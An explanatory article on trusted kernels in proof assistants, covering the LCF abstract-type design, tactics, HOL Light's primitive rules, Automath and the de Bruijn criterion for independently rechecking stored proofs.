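# Small trusted kernels in theorem provers: the LCF architecture, the de Bruijn criterion and what they teach about proof-gated AI agents

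## Formal proofs, proof assistants and what it means to trust them

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in an artificial language, where each step must follow one of a short, fixed list of rules, so a computer can check it without understanding the subject. A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program in which people or other programs build formal proofs and the computer checks them. Mathematicians use proof assistants for arguments too long or intricate for referees, and engineers use them to prove that a processor, a compiler or an operating system meets its specification. The best-known systems are the HOL family, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean.

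The case for formal proofs starts from the weakness of ordinary peer review. Harrison's *Formal Proof* (2008) gives the example of the four-colour theorem, which states that any map needs at most four colours to keep neighbouring regions distinct. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for a decade before somebody found the flaw. Later, a panel of twelve referees could not check all of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Hales responded with a project to check the proof by machine. He and his collaborators finished it in August 2014 with HOL Light and Isabelle, as Gordon reports in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (2015).

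Strictly, a formal proof is a finite list of formulas. Each entry is an axiom, or an assumption declared openly, or a formula that one of the logic's rules yields from earlier entries. A tiny example needs three rules about the word "and". From "X and Y" one may conclude X (the left rule). From "X and Y" one may conclude Y (the right rule). From X and Y as separate entries one may conclude "X and Y" (the pairing rule). Here is a derivation of "B and A" from "A and B":

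1. A and B (assumption)
2. B (from line 1, by the right rule)
3. A (from line 1, by the left rule)
4. B and A (from lines 2 and 3, by the pairing rule)

To check line 2, a program looks up line 1, confirms that it has the form "X and Y", and compares the part after "and" with the formula on line 2. If the last step cited lines 3 and 2 in that order, the pairing rule would yield "A and B", which doesn't match the formula on the last line, so the program would reject the proof. The check is the same whether A stands for "it is raining" or for the Riemann hypothesis. Most logics also have a rule that turns the list into a proof of "if A and B, then B and A", with no remaining assumptions.

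### Finding a proof and checking one

Harrison illustrates the difference between finding and checking proofs by numbering all possible proofs and statements. He writes Proves(m, n) when proof number m is a valid proof of statement number n, and Provable(n) when Proves(m, n) holds for some m. A program can decide Proves(m, n) for any pair by going down the list as above. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide Provable(n) for every n, even in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A program can try m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if a proof exists, it will eventually find it. If none exists, the search may run forever, and there may never be a sign of which case it is.

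Finding a proof takes much more work than checking one, even when a short proof exists. If ten rule applications are possible at every point, there are 10²⁰ candidate lists of twenty steps, but checking any one of them takes only twenty comparisons. Real search programs rule out most of these candidates, but finding a proof still takes more work than checking it.

In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) set out to determine which of the 4,694 simplest equational laws for a single operation (identities such as x·y = y·x) imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions. When one law implies another, a finite chain of substitutions proves it and anybody can check the chain, but no algorithm can decide in general whether such a chain exists. The hardest refutation of an implication took several months to establish and formalise, and came to just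 over 4,000 lines of Lean. More than fifty people took part, many of them strangers to one another, and automated provers supplied a large share of the proofs. The organisers could accept all these contributions because Lean checked them the same way whether a person or a program had produced them.

Designs for trustworthy proof software separate the proposer, which searches for a proof, from the checker, the trusted part that accepts or rejects it. The proposer may be a person, a clumsy script or an AI model. Its mistakes waste time but don't lead to false results, so long as the checker works and the proposer cannot tamper with it. The checker does not have to be fast. The mathematician Andrej Bauer argued on his blog, Mathematics and Computation (2016), that a checker might as well be allowed to run forever on some inputs, since the search programs that use it may do so anyway. This doesn't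 affect correctness, because a proof is accepted only if the checker finishes and approves it.

### Proof assistants, tactics and kernels

Nobody writes out the proof of a serious theorem by hand in steps as small as those above. Bourbaki, the collective of French mathematicians, judged that even the tiniest proof at the start of their *Theory of Sets* would need several hundred signs, and abandoned the idea of writing proofs in full detail. Computers made such proofs more practical. Harrison describes a spectrum from pure proof checkers, which need the whole proof from the user, to automated theorem provers, which need only the statement. Proof assistants fall in between, with the user giving hints and outlines and the software filling in the rest.

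Much of the filling in is the work of tactics. A tactic is a program that tries to build a proof or to reduce a goal to simpler goals. In Lean, the example from above looks like this:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem and gives the assumption "A and B" the name `h`. The tactic `constructor` then works backwards, splitting the goal "B and A" into two goals, B and A. The remaining lines solve them with the right and left halves of `h`. From these steps Lean builds a single expression, `And.intro h.right h.left`, which is the four-line proof in another notation. Here `h` is line 1, `h.right` is line 2, `h.left` is line 3, and `And.intro` is the pairing rule used in line 4.

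Real tactics also search libraries, simplify algebra and run whole decision procedures. They have bugs like any other large program, and users write their own. This is safe because only one part of a proof assistant, the kernel, determines whether something counts as proved. A faulty tactic may fail, or may prove a different theorem from the one its user wanted, but it cannot produce a false theorem, as Gordon explains of LCF, the system that introduced programmable tactics in the 1970s.

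Kernels work in two ways. In Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, tactics produce a finished proof as an expression, and the kernel checks it. The Coq manual describes the kernel as a type checker, a program that confirms that an expression has its stated type. In HOL and Isabelle, only the kernel's functions can create an object of type "theorem". Harrison compares this to an operating system, where only the kernel may run in the processor's privileged mode.

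| System | Logic | Does it store proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| HOL4, HOL Light | Classical higher-order logic: typed, with "for all" ranging over functions and properties as well as objects | Not by default; the steps exist only while the program runs |
| Isabelle | A small general logic in which users define others; most work is in Isabelle/HOL, a version of higher-order logic | Not by default |
| Rocq | Calculus of Inductive Constructions, a dependent type theory: types can mention values, and a proof is an expression whose type is the theorem | Yes, as expressions in compiled library files |
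| Lean | A close relative of Rocq's logic, with technical differences | Yes, as expressions in compiled library files |
| Metamath | None built in; its main library states the axioms of ZFC set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics | Yes, as lists of steps in the library itself |

The last column needs some care, because a stored proof can be far from the line-by-line list of the textbook definition. Bauer called the contents of Coq's compiled files "half-digested stuff", because a checker may still have to do a great deal of computation that the file leaves out. Two systems that both store proofs may therefore leave very different amounts of work to whoever rechecks them. In *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk trace HOL's practice of discarding proofs to a time when stored proofs quickly filled a computer's memory.

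The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for anyone to have good reason to believe an accepted proof. What to include is partly a matter of taste. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes the source code of whichever checker the reader uses, and adds the compiler when a proof relies on running compiled code. A stricter definition would always include the compiler that built the checker, the operating system and the processor. Projects can also add trusted parts of their own. In the Equational Theories Project, Lean checked 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations directly. Programs outside Lean then derived the remaining millions of results by chaining implications together and by reversing the order of the operation, so trusting the full set of results means trusting those programs as well as Lean.

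### One accepted proof of False

A soundness bug is a fault that lets the checker accept a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms. Most software faults do local damage. The early Pentium processors had a flaw in their division instruction, and it spoiled certain quotients while leaving the others correct. Soundness bugs are different, because of a fact about logic. Write False for the statement that is never true, and suppose that a fault in the kernel lets a proof of it through. Then, for any statement P whatever:

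1. False (accepted because of the bug)
2. If False, then P (a law of the logic)
3. P (from lines 1 and 2)

P can be "1 = 2", the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. "If X, then P" fails only when X is true and P is not, and False is never true, so line 2 cannot fail. The HOL systems define False as "every statement is true", so any P follows from it directly.

A smaller error is hardly safer. If a bug lets through only one wrong equation, 2 + 2 = 5, the system can still prove that 2 + 2 is not 5. Together these give False, from which any statement follows, as in the three lines above. A wrongly accepted statement would avoid this only if it contradicted nothing that the system can prove.

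Lean has had such a fault. The release notes of Lean (2026) for version 4.32.1, dated 22 July, describe a kernel bug that let a malicious metaprogram (code that runs while Lean processes a proof file) get the kernel to accept "a proof of False, or any other theorem".

When a kernel has a soundness bug, proofs that don't touch the faulty case are still valid, and many users will never notice the bug. But users can no longer conclude that a theorem follows from the axioms just because the kernel accepted its proof. How much this matters depends on whether any person or program is looking for the bug.

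### Consistent logic, correct program, right statement

When people say that a computer has verified something, they usually conflate three questions: whether the logic is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive False from its axioms using its rules; whether the proof assistant implements that logic; and whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. The answer to any one of these can be no even when the answers to the other two are yes.

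Logical systems have turned out to be inconsistent before. Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of mathematics allowed the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set is a member of itself exactly when it is not, which is Russell's paradox, so even a bug-free proof checker for Frege's logic would accept a proof of False. Type theory, the ancestor of the logics in Rocq and Lean, had a similar problem. Per Martin-Löf had to replace his first version in 1972, after Girard's paradox showed that it was inconsistent.

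Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency, so the evidence has to come from a model of the logic in another theory that people already trust, and from long use without a contradiction. In the forum thread *Why is Coq consistent?*, a participant listed a set-theoretic model of Rocq and another from homotopy type theory, and said that, as far as they knew, these cover large parts of the system but not all of it. This is one person's recollection, though it is consistent with Rocq having kept gaining features.

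Users can also make a consistent logic inconsistent by adding an axiom that contradicts the others. Bolan and colleagues rightly distinguish this from a soundness bug, since the kernel has correctly checked a proof that rests on bad axioms. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a theorem that needs only the three standard ones does not have this problem.

A small kernel makes it easier to check that the program implements the logic correctly, because a short program is easier to read, reimplement and perhaps prove correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an attempt to prove correct a Lean checker written in Lean itself, with proofs about parts of it. The project guards separately against errors in the abstract theory and errors in the code, and the proof attempt had already exposed one soundness bug, since repaired. A smaller kernel does not help if the logic is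 inconsistent or the theorem is badly chosen.

No checker can determine whether a theorem's statement expresses what people meant to prove. For proofs about computer systems, Harrison describes a chain from the actual system to a mathematical model, then to a mathematical specification, and finally to the actual requirements. Formal verification connects the model to the specification, while the other two connections depend on human judgement. Bolan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for pure mathematics, where they consider a correct proof of a badly worded theorem worthless and human review the only safeguard. Lean's reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks. Even after the strictest, the remaining assumptions include the soundness of the logic, the correctness of the kernel's code, and the absence of human error or misleading presentation in the statement.

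Even ordinary subtraction can make a theorem misleading. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so by convention subtraction stops at zero and 0 − 1 = 0, as the *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. Most proof assistants adopt a similar convention because it spares users a side condition at every subtraction. Suppose a programmer models bank balances as natural numbers and proves that the balance minus any withdrawal is never below zero. The kernel accepts the proof, and the theorem is true, but it also holds for a withdrawal of a million from an account that contains ten. Rechecking the proof with another kernel would not reveal the problem, so somebody has to read the statement and know how Lean defines subtraction.

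## The LCF architecture: theorems that only the kernel can make

HOL and Isabelle use a design in which only the kernel can create theorems. The computer scientist Robin Milner devised it in the 1970s, partly to save memory.

Milner had written an automatic theorem prover at Swansea, hoping to prove programs correct, but it could prove very little. At Stanford he built a program that checked the steps while a person directed the proof. It took its name, LCF, from its logic, the Logic for Computable Functions, which Dana Scott had devised in 1969 for reasoning about recursive functions. *Logic for Computable Functions* (Milner, 1972) described the first version, now known as Stanford LCF. A user typed in a goal and issued commands that split it into subgoals. The induction command, for instance, replaced a claim about all numbers with a base case and an induction step. A simplifier dealt with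 the easy subgoals.

Stanford LCF built a tree of the whole proof in memory as the user worked. The PDP-10 computer at Stanford's AI laboratory had about one megabyte of memory, shared by dozens of researchers, and large proofs could use it up. The commands were also fixed, so users who kept repeating the same ten steps could not bundle them into a new command. As Gordon points out, users had to trust that the existing commands split goals correctly. Simply letting users add commands would have made the system less trustworthy, because each new command would also have had to be trusted.

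Around 1973 Milner moved to Edinburgh and started on a successor, Edinburgh LCF, with Lockwood Morris and Malcolm Newey, and later Mike Gordon and Chris Wadsworth. They designed a programming language for it, ML (short for "meta language"), in which users could write their own proof commands. To save memory, the system performed the steps of a proof but kept only the result. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for later ones.

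Once the proof steps are gone, however, a theorem looks the same in memory as an unproved formula that somebody has typed in. Milner used ML's type system to distinguish them.

### A miniature kernel

An abstract type is a data type whose internal representation is accessible only through a fixed set of functions. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) gives the example of a dictionary: the rest of the program can insert, update and delete entries, but it cannot directly access the tree that holds them. Milner made "theorem" an abstract type, and the functions that produce its values are the inference rules of the logic.

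Here is a miniature kernel for the rules about "and" from the earlier example. The notation Γ ⊢ p means that p follows from the assumptions in the set Γ.

```
module Kernel
  exports: the type thm, but not its constructor Thm
           assume, and_left, and_right, and_intro
           functions that read a theorem's two parts

  type thm = Thm(assumptions, conclusion)

  assume(p)       = Thm({p}, p)

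  and_left(t)     = if t is Γ ⊢ X ∧ Y then Thm(Γ, X) else fail

  and_right(t)    = if t is Γ ⊢ X ∧ Y then Thm(Γ, Y) else fail

  and_intro(t, u) = if t is Γ ⊢ X and u is Δ ⊢ Y
                    then Thm(Γ ∪ Δ, X ∧ Y)
end
```

Code outside the module can call the four rules and read what a theorem contains. It cannot use `Thm`, which builds a theorem directly, because the module does not export it. The compiler rejects a script containing `Thm({}, 1 = 2)` before it runs. Hurd's *Structure mlibKernel* documents a real kernel of this kind for first-order logic, in which any program may take a theorem apart but only the primitive rules may create one.

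It follows that every value of type `thm` is a theorem, meaning that its conclusion follows from its assumptions by the rules of the logic. To see this, number the values in the order in which a running program creates them, and suppose that all the values before the n-th are theorems. Only four functions can have created the n-th:

- `assume(p)` creates p ⊢ p, which is a theorem for any p.
- `and_left(t)` needs an earlier value t, which by supposition is a theorem Γ ⊢ X ∧ Y. The left rule then yields Γ ⊢ X. The case of `and_right` is the same, with Y for X.
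- `and_intro(t, u)` needs two earlier values, again both theorems. If X follows from Γ and Y follows from Δ, then X ∧ Y follows from Γ and Δ together.

So the n-th value is a theorem too. The first value must come from `assume`, since the other functions take a theorem as input, and the rest follow by induction.

The argument holds for any program that calls the functions, whether it is a ten-line script or a million lines of bad search code, and even if its author is careless or dishonest. Milner could therefore let users write their own commands without asking anybody to trust them.

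### What the argument assumes

The induction needs the four functions to implement the rules correctly. Suppose the programmer slips in `and_intro` and writes `Thm(Γ, X ∧ Y)`, losing the assumptions of the second theorem. Then anybody can do this:

1. `assume(1 = 1)` gives 1 = 1 ⊢ 1 = 1.
2. `assume(False)` gives False ⊢ False, which is harmless.
3. `and_intro` on these two gives 1 = 1 ⊢ (1 = 1) ∧ False.
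4. `and_right` on that gives 1 = 1 ⊢ False.

The two-character mistake makes the whole system worthless. The abstract type doesn't protect against it, because the faulty code is inside the module.

The argument also requires that the programming language's type checker work correctly, that nothing can alter a theorem once it exists, and that programs cannot bypass the types. Harrison writes in *HOL Light* that a theorem's validity rests on the primitive rules and on the type checking of OCaml, the dialect of ML in which he wrote the system. But OCaml's standard library includes a function, `Obj.magic`, that makes the type checker treat any value as having any type, so a script can use it to pass off an ordinary pair as a `thm`. The architecture therefore protects better against mistakes than against cheating, since nobody uses `Obj.magic` this way by accident.

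In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) defines the architecture as one in which a proof assistant encapsulates the rules of its logic in an abstract data type and is written in a strongly typed language that supports such types. He adds that people often use "LCF" for other things that Edinburgh LCF introduced, such as tactics. A system can have tactics without an LCF kernel, and the miniature kernel above has no tactics yet.

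### Tactics and their justification functions

With the four rules alone, a user proves things forwards, from assumptions to conclusion. The proof of "B and A" from "A and B" takes four calls:

```
t1 = assume(A ∧ B)         gives  A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B
t2 = and_right(t1)         gives  A ∧ B ⊢ B
t3 = and_left(t1)          gives  A ∧ B ⊢ A
t4 = and_intro(t2, t3)     gives  A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A
```

This works for small proofs, but people usually prefer to start from the statement they want and break it down. Milner's tactics let them do that while the kernel still works forwards.

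A goal pairs a set of assumptions with a formula that the user wants to derive from them. It contains the same data as a theorem, but its type is an ordinary pair, so anyone can construct one. A tactic is a function that takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals and a justification function (Milner called it a validation). The justification function takes a list of theorems, one for each subgoal, and should return a theorem that achieves the original goal. Sannella (2009) gives the ML type of a tactic as `goal -> (goal list * (thm list -> thm))`.

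A theorem achieves a goal if its conclusion is the goal's formula and its assumptions are all among the goal's assumptions. Milner called a tactic valid if its justification function returns a theorem that achieves the goal whenever it receives theorems that achieve the subgoals. The tactic type does not enforce validity, so an ML programmer can write an invalid tactic that type-checks.

The example needs a tactic that splits a goal and two that finish one off:

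```
split_tac(Γ, X ∧ Y) =
    subgoals:       (Γ, X) and (Γ, Y)
    justification:  [t, u] -> and_intro(t, u)

right_tac(Γ, Y) =                 (if Γ contains some X ∧ Y)
    subgoals:       none
    justification:  [] -> and_right(assume(X ∧ Y))

left_tac(Γ, X) =                  (if Γ contains some X ∧ Y)
    subgoals:       none
    justification:  [] -> and_left(assume(X ∧ Y))
```

Each of them fails on a goal of the wrong form. The backward proof starts from the goal ({A ∧ B}, B ∧ A):

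1. `split_tac` returns the subgoals ({A ∧ B}, B) and ({A ∧ B}, A), with a justification function J1.
2. `right_tac` solves ({A ∧ B}, B), leaving no subgoals, with a justification function J2.
3. `left_tac` solves ({A ∧ B}, A) in the same way, with a justification function J3.

No goals remain, but the kernel has not run yet, so there is no theorem. The user now evaluates J1([J2([]), J3([])]). J2 makes A ∧ B ⊢ B, J3 makes A ∧ B ⊢ A, and J1 passes both to `and_intro`, which returns A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A. The kernel calls are the same as in the forward proof, except that `assume` runs twice.

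The first users of Edinburgh LCF did all this by hand. *Memories* (Paulson, 2022) describes binding the list of subgoals to one name and the justification function to another, then repeating this for each subgoal. Paulson soon wrote a package that tracked the open goals and ran the justification functions automatically.

Operators that Milner called tacticals combine tactics into larger ones. `THEN` applies one tactic and then applies another to every subgoal the first leaves, `ORELSE` tries a second tactic if the first fails, and `REPEAT` applies a tactic until it fails. Tacticals also combine the tactics' justification functions. In HOL Light, m + n = n + m can be proved for all natural numbers by using `THEN` to join an induction tactic to one that rewrites with known facts about addition.

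### What a faulty tactic can do

Most faulty tactics fail without producing a false theorem. Suppose a bug in `split_tac` makes it omit the second subgoal, so that it reduces "B and A" to B alone. The user proves B, sees no open goals and believes the proof is finished. The justification function then receives one theorem where it needs two, and ML raises an exception. The user finds out only then that the time spent on B was wasted.

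A tactic can also prove the wrong theorem. If the justification function of `split_tac` calls `and_intro(u, t)` instead of `and_intro(t, u)`, the example ends with A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B, which is a valid theorem but not the one the user asked for. Harrison recommends sanity checks to guard against this, and comparing the final theorem with the original goal is enough to catch it.

A tactic can return its own goal as the only subgoal, with a justification function that returns whatever theorem it receives. Such a tactic is valid by Milner's definition, but `REPEAT` will apply it forever.

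None of these can make a `thm` that the rules don't allow. A tactic whose justification function returns `Thm(Γ, B ∧ A)` outright won't compile outside the kernel.

The protection extends to large programs. HOL Light has a procedure for real arithmetic that proves, for example, that if |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d, then |(a + b) − c| < d + e. Harrison wrote several dozen pages of code for it. Users can rely on its results without reading that code, because the code only determines which kernel functions are called and in what order.

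### HOL, HOL Light and Isabelle

Scott's logic suited proofs about the meaning of programs and little else, and LCF itself fell out of use, but its architecture survived in other systems. Paulson had extended the Edinburgh system and made it faster, and his version was called Cambridge LCF. Gordon, who wanted to verify hardware, adapted Cambridge LCF to classical higher-order logic and launched the result as HOL in 1986.

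HOL also dealt with a weakness that the abstract type did not address. Harrison (2023), in *HOL Light from the foundations*, notes that users of Edinburgh LCF normally introduced new concepts by asserting axioms, and that it was quite easy to assert inconsistent ones. Even a flawless kernel can derive False from inconsistent axioms. HOL users instead define new concepts from old ones. To introduce a constant c, they give a term t that the logic can already express, and the kernel returns the theorem c = t. To introduce a type, they pick out a subset of an existing type and give the kernel a theorem that the subset is not empty. These definitions should never make a consistent logic inconsistent. The first versions in HOL could, and the developers added conditions after two users noticed the problem.

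HOL Light, which Harrison began with Konrad Slind in the 1990s, reduces the kernel further. Its logic starts with ten rules and one constant, equality. In the table, λx. s stands for the function that takes x to s.

| Rule | The theorem it creates |
|---|---|
| REFL | t = t |
| TRANS | s = u, from s = t and t = u |
| MK_COMB | s(u) = t(v), from s = t and u = v |
| ABS | (λx. s) = (λx. t), from s = t, provided no assumption mentions x as a free variable |
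| BETA | (λx. t)(x) = t |
| ASSUME | p, on the assumption p |
| EQ_MP | q, from p = q and p |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | p = q, from a proof of p that may assume q and a proof of q that may assume p |
| INST | A copy of a theorem with terms in place of variables |
| INST_TYPE | A copy of a theorem with types in place of type variables |

HOL Light's kernel has no rule for "and". Instead, HOL Light defines p ∧ q as the equation (λf. f p q) = (λf. f ⊤ ⊤), where ⊤ is truth. The left-hand function passes p and q to any f, and the right-hand one passes ⊤ twice, so they are equal exactly when p and q are both true. The rules `and_left`, `and_right` and `and_intro` then become ordinary programs outside the kernel, as do the rules for "or", "not" and "there exists".

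*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) states the three axioms that complete the logic. Extensionality makes two functions equal if they give the same output for every input. The axiom of choice gives a way to select a member from any non-empty set. The axiom of infinity posits a function from some type to itself that is one-to-one but does not reach every member, which is possible only if the type is infinite.

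Debian's *fusion.ml* (2012), the Linux distribution's copy of the kernel source, has 671 lines including comments and exports thirteen functions that create theorems. Ten are the rules above, two define constants and types, and one, `new_axiom`, turns any formula into a theorem without a proof. A comment in the code says that TRANS can be derived from the other rules and is there for speed, so nine rules would be enough.

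Any code can call `new_axiom`, so a tactic can "prove" its goal by declaring it an axiom. The induction argument therefore shows only that every theorem follows from the recorded axioms. The kernel adds each new axiom to a list that anyone can print, and a reader of a HOL Light proof should check that the list contains only the three standard axioms.

In HOL, each primitive rule is an ML function, so a logic with dozens of primitive rules needs dozens of functions, which are tedious to write and easy to get wrong. In Paulson's Isabelle, the type `thm` instead implements a small general logic, in which users write the rules of other logics as templates. The left rule for "and" is roughly "from ?X ∧ ?Y, conclude ?X", where the question marks are placeholders. The kernel applies it by unification, which looks for placeholder values that make two expressions equal. Isabelle has supported constructive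 type theory and set theory in this way. Higher-order logic did not fit at first because the templates could not refer to types, and Paulson and colleagues explain that the developers had to extend both the framework's type system and its unification procedure. Gordon judges Isabelle's trusted core considerably more complex than HOL's because it includes unification. A user who writes down a wrong rule still gets an unsound logic.

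### Proofs that the kernel performs but does not store

A `thm` does not need to store its proof, just as a dictionary does not need a record of every insertion and deletion to hold the right entries. The program could not have obtained the value without performing every step of the proof, so the value itself is the evidence. Paulson reports the computer scientist Talia Ringer's phrase for this, "ephemeral proof objects". The steps of a complete proof are all performed, one after another, but the proof never exists as a whole.

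This saves a lot of memory, because a theorem that took a million steps to prove takes up no more space than its statement. Milner needed this to fit proofs into about a megabyte. Paulson, who wrote on a machine with 32 gigabytes, says it's still not hard to run out, because proofs have grown as fast as computers.

The LCF architecture doesn't save time, because the kernel has to perform every primitive step at least once. Gordon describes a debate of at least twenty years about whether the assurance is worth the slowdown. Two well-known provers, PVS and ACL2, did not adopt Milner's design. A HOL tactic that reimplemented ACL2's main search heuristics could not match ACL2 in generality or speed.

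One remedy is to search for the proof with a fast program, possibly written in C, that makes no theorems. HOL then replays only the successful steps through the kernel. Another remedy is to prove one general theorem and instantiate it many times, instead of repeating the same steps. Richard Boulton's "lazy theorems" postpone the kernel's work by pairing a formula with a procedure that will prove it. The user can work with the lazy theorem straight away and run the slow procedure later.

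The main drawback of the LCF architecture is that it does not produce a proof that others can check independently. Paulson, who favours the architecture, acknowledges that a sceptic therefore has to trust the kernel. The sceptic can rerun the original script, but that uses the same kernel, including any bugs it has.

An LCF kernel can, however, store proofs. Hurd's kernel keeps with each theorem the rule that created it and the theorems it came from. Debian's *fusion.ml.diff* (2019), a patch to HOL Light's kernel, adds a data type for proofs with thirteen constructors, one for each function that creates theorems. Storing proofs uses the memory that Milner set out to save, but it lets a separate program recheck them.

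## The de Bruijn criterion: proofs that any small program can recheck

A few years before Edinburgh LCF, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built a system that stored proofs as fully detailed text for a separate program to check.

### Automath

De Bruijn began work on his Automath system in Eindhoven around 1967. Harrison and colleagues trace part of the idea to a very complicated proof he had checked by hand, writing all the steps on a large sheet of paper and drawing lines to mark how far each assumption extended.

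Automath users supplied every step of a proof, and the system only checked it. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn compares an automatic prover to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose his topics, and a checker to a student, who has to understand whatever he is taught. Most of de Bruijn's students, who had studied mathematics but no logic, needed about a hundred hours to learn the system and produce a checked proof of a textbook theorem.

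An Automath text is a list of lines called a book, and each line may refer only to lines above it. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, explain that each line introduces an assumption or variable, defines a name, or postulates something without defining it, such as an axiom. A theorem is a definition in which the new name stands for the proof.

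To test the system, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, following Landau in every detail. The translation had 13,433 lines, and a program by I. Zandleven checked it. A reader who trusted the program had to accept only 26 lines, the postulates, without proof. De Bruijn recalls that memory was a problem on the computers of the early 1970s, but speed never was.

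The original programs are long out of use, but the texts can still be checked without them. In *Automath*, Wiedijk presents a new checker, written in C decades later, that handles the dialect Jutting used.

### A proof as an expression with a type

A type classifies an expression, as in "3 : natural number", where the colon means "is a". De Bruijn applied the same notation to proofs. Suppose a theorem reads "Let x be a real number and assume p(x) > 3. Then q(x) < 5", and Γ is an earlier proof of p(a + b) > 3. To conclude that q(a + b) < 5, the user gives the checker a + b for x and Γ for the assumption. The checker confirms that a + b has the type "real number" and that Γ has the type "proof of p(a + b) > 3". It uses the same procedure for both and does not need to distinguish numbers from proofs.

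Rocq and Lean go one step further and treat the statement itself as the type of its proofs. A proof of "if A, then B" is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and the arrow in A → B stands for both the implication and the type of such functions. Here is a complete proof in Lean, without tactics:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) : (A → B) → (B → C) → (A → C) :=
  fun f g a => g (f a)
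```

The first line states that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The second line is the proof. Read aloud, it goes: "Take a proof f that A implies B, a proof g that B implies C, and a proof a of A. Apply f to a, which gives a proof of B. Apply g to that, which gives a proof of C." To check it, the kernel works out the type of each part:

1. f has type A → B, g has type B → C, and a has type A.
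2. `f a` is legal, because f takes a proof of A and a is one. Its type is B.
3. `g (f a)` is legal, because g takes a proof of B. Its type is C.
4. The whole function therefore has type (A → B) → (B → C) → (A → C), which matches the statement.

If the author had written `f (g a)`, the check would have failed at `g a`, because `g` takes a proof of B and `a` is a proof of A. For the same reason, a compiler rejects a program that passes a date to a function that expects a number. Proof checking in these systems is type checking, so the kernel needs no separate rules for judging whether an argument is valid.

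Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence, after Haskell Curry and William Howard. According to Harrison and colleagues, de Bruijn found it mostly on his own.

"For all" works the same way. A proof that every x has some property is a function that takes any x and returns a proof that this x has it. Geuvers and Nederpelt use this to prove that A ⊆ C, given a proof u that A ⊆ B and a proof v that B ⊆ C. In Lean's notation their proof is `fun x z => v x (u x z)`. It takes an element x and a proof z that x is in A. Then `u x z` proves that x is in B, and applying v to x and that proof gives a proof that x is in C.

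The type of u is A ⊆ B, which does not look like a function type, so the checker has to replace ⊆ by its definition, "every x in A is in B", before it can apply u to anything. Two expressions that become the same after such unfolding and computation are definitionally equal, and the kernel treats them as the same without any proof step. Checking the Landau translation took more than 20,000 unfoldings of definitions and more than 6,000 applications of a function to its argument. Sometimes the program had too many possible orders of unfolding to try. De Bruijn was willing to help it by adding a lemma or a definition to the book, which meant extra work for the author but no change to the checker.

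### The criterion

De Bruijn emphasised that checking formal proofs is a good job for a program, even though programs have bugs. The program only has to check that each step obeys one of a small number of rules, so it can be short enough for a mathematician to read even when the proof runs to megabytes. Barendregt and Wiedijk made this a test for proof assistants in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*. A system satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it allows "the possibility of independent checking by a small program".

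In practice a system has to meet three conditions:

- It stores the proof in full, or can write it out. The script that the user typed is not enough, because it consists of calls to tactics, and only the original system can turn those into logical steps.
- The rules are few and public. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, counted 108 rules in the published description of a proof assistant called Nuprl, with several pages of side conditions in ordinary prose. He gives the calculus of constructions, from which Rocq's logic grew, eight.
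- A sceptic can write a checker from the published rules without borrowing code from the original system.

The last condition answers the old question of who checks the checker. If a complicated tool checks proofs, people will want another tool to check that one, and so on. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, argues that the final tool in the series must be simple enough to stop the regress. De Bruijn gives a reason why this tool should also come from somebody else. He writes that if a person tells us a doubtful story, we shouldn't be reassured when the same person declares in the same tone that it is true.

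The criterion sets no limit on how large a "small" program may be, and type theory can require a larger one. Barendregt and Wiedijk describe a Poincaré principle, under which certain equations need no proof if an algorithm can check them. A proof that relies on this principle can leave out a long computation, but every checker must then be able to perform it. They concede that this puts some strain on the criterion, but defend the principle because the basic steps of computation are simple. The steps are simple, but a checker that runs them one at a time may be too slow for real libraries, and the code that makes it fast is harder to read.

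### Comparison with an LCF kernel

| | LCF kernel | Stored proofs |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | The theorem | The theorem and its proof |
| Who can recheck | Anyone who reruns the script in the same system | Anyone with a checker for the logic, including one they wrote themselves |
| What a sceptic must trust, besides the logic | The system's kernel and the programming language that protects it | The sceptic's own checker and the machine it runs on |
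| Memory and time | Little memory; the kernel performs each step while the script runs | Space for every proof; a second pass to recheck, without the search |
| When somebody finds a kernel bug later | Users rerun the scripts, searches included, on the repaired kernel | Users run a repaired or different checker over the stored proofs |

The faulty `and_intro` from the miniature kernel, which loses the second theorem's assumptions, shows the difference. An LCF system with that fault ends up holding 1 = 1 ⊢ False, with no record of how it got there. If the system had stored the proof, the record would read:

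1. Assume 1 = 1.
2. Assume False.
3. Pair lines 1 and 2.
4. Take the right half of line 3.

A checker written by someone who didn't make the same mistake keeps both assumptions at line 3 and derives 1 = 1, False ⊢ False. That result is harmless, but it isn't the theorem the first system claimed, so the recheck fails and the record shows where. If the second programmer had made the same mistake, the recheck would not catch it.

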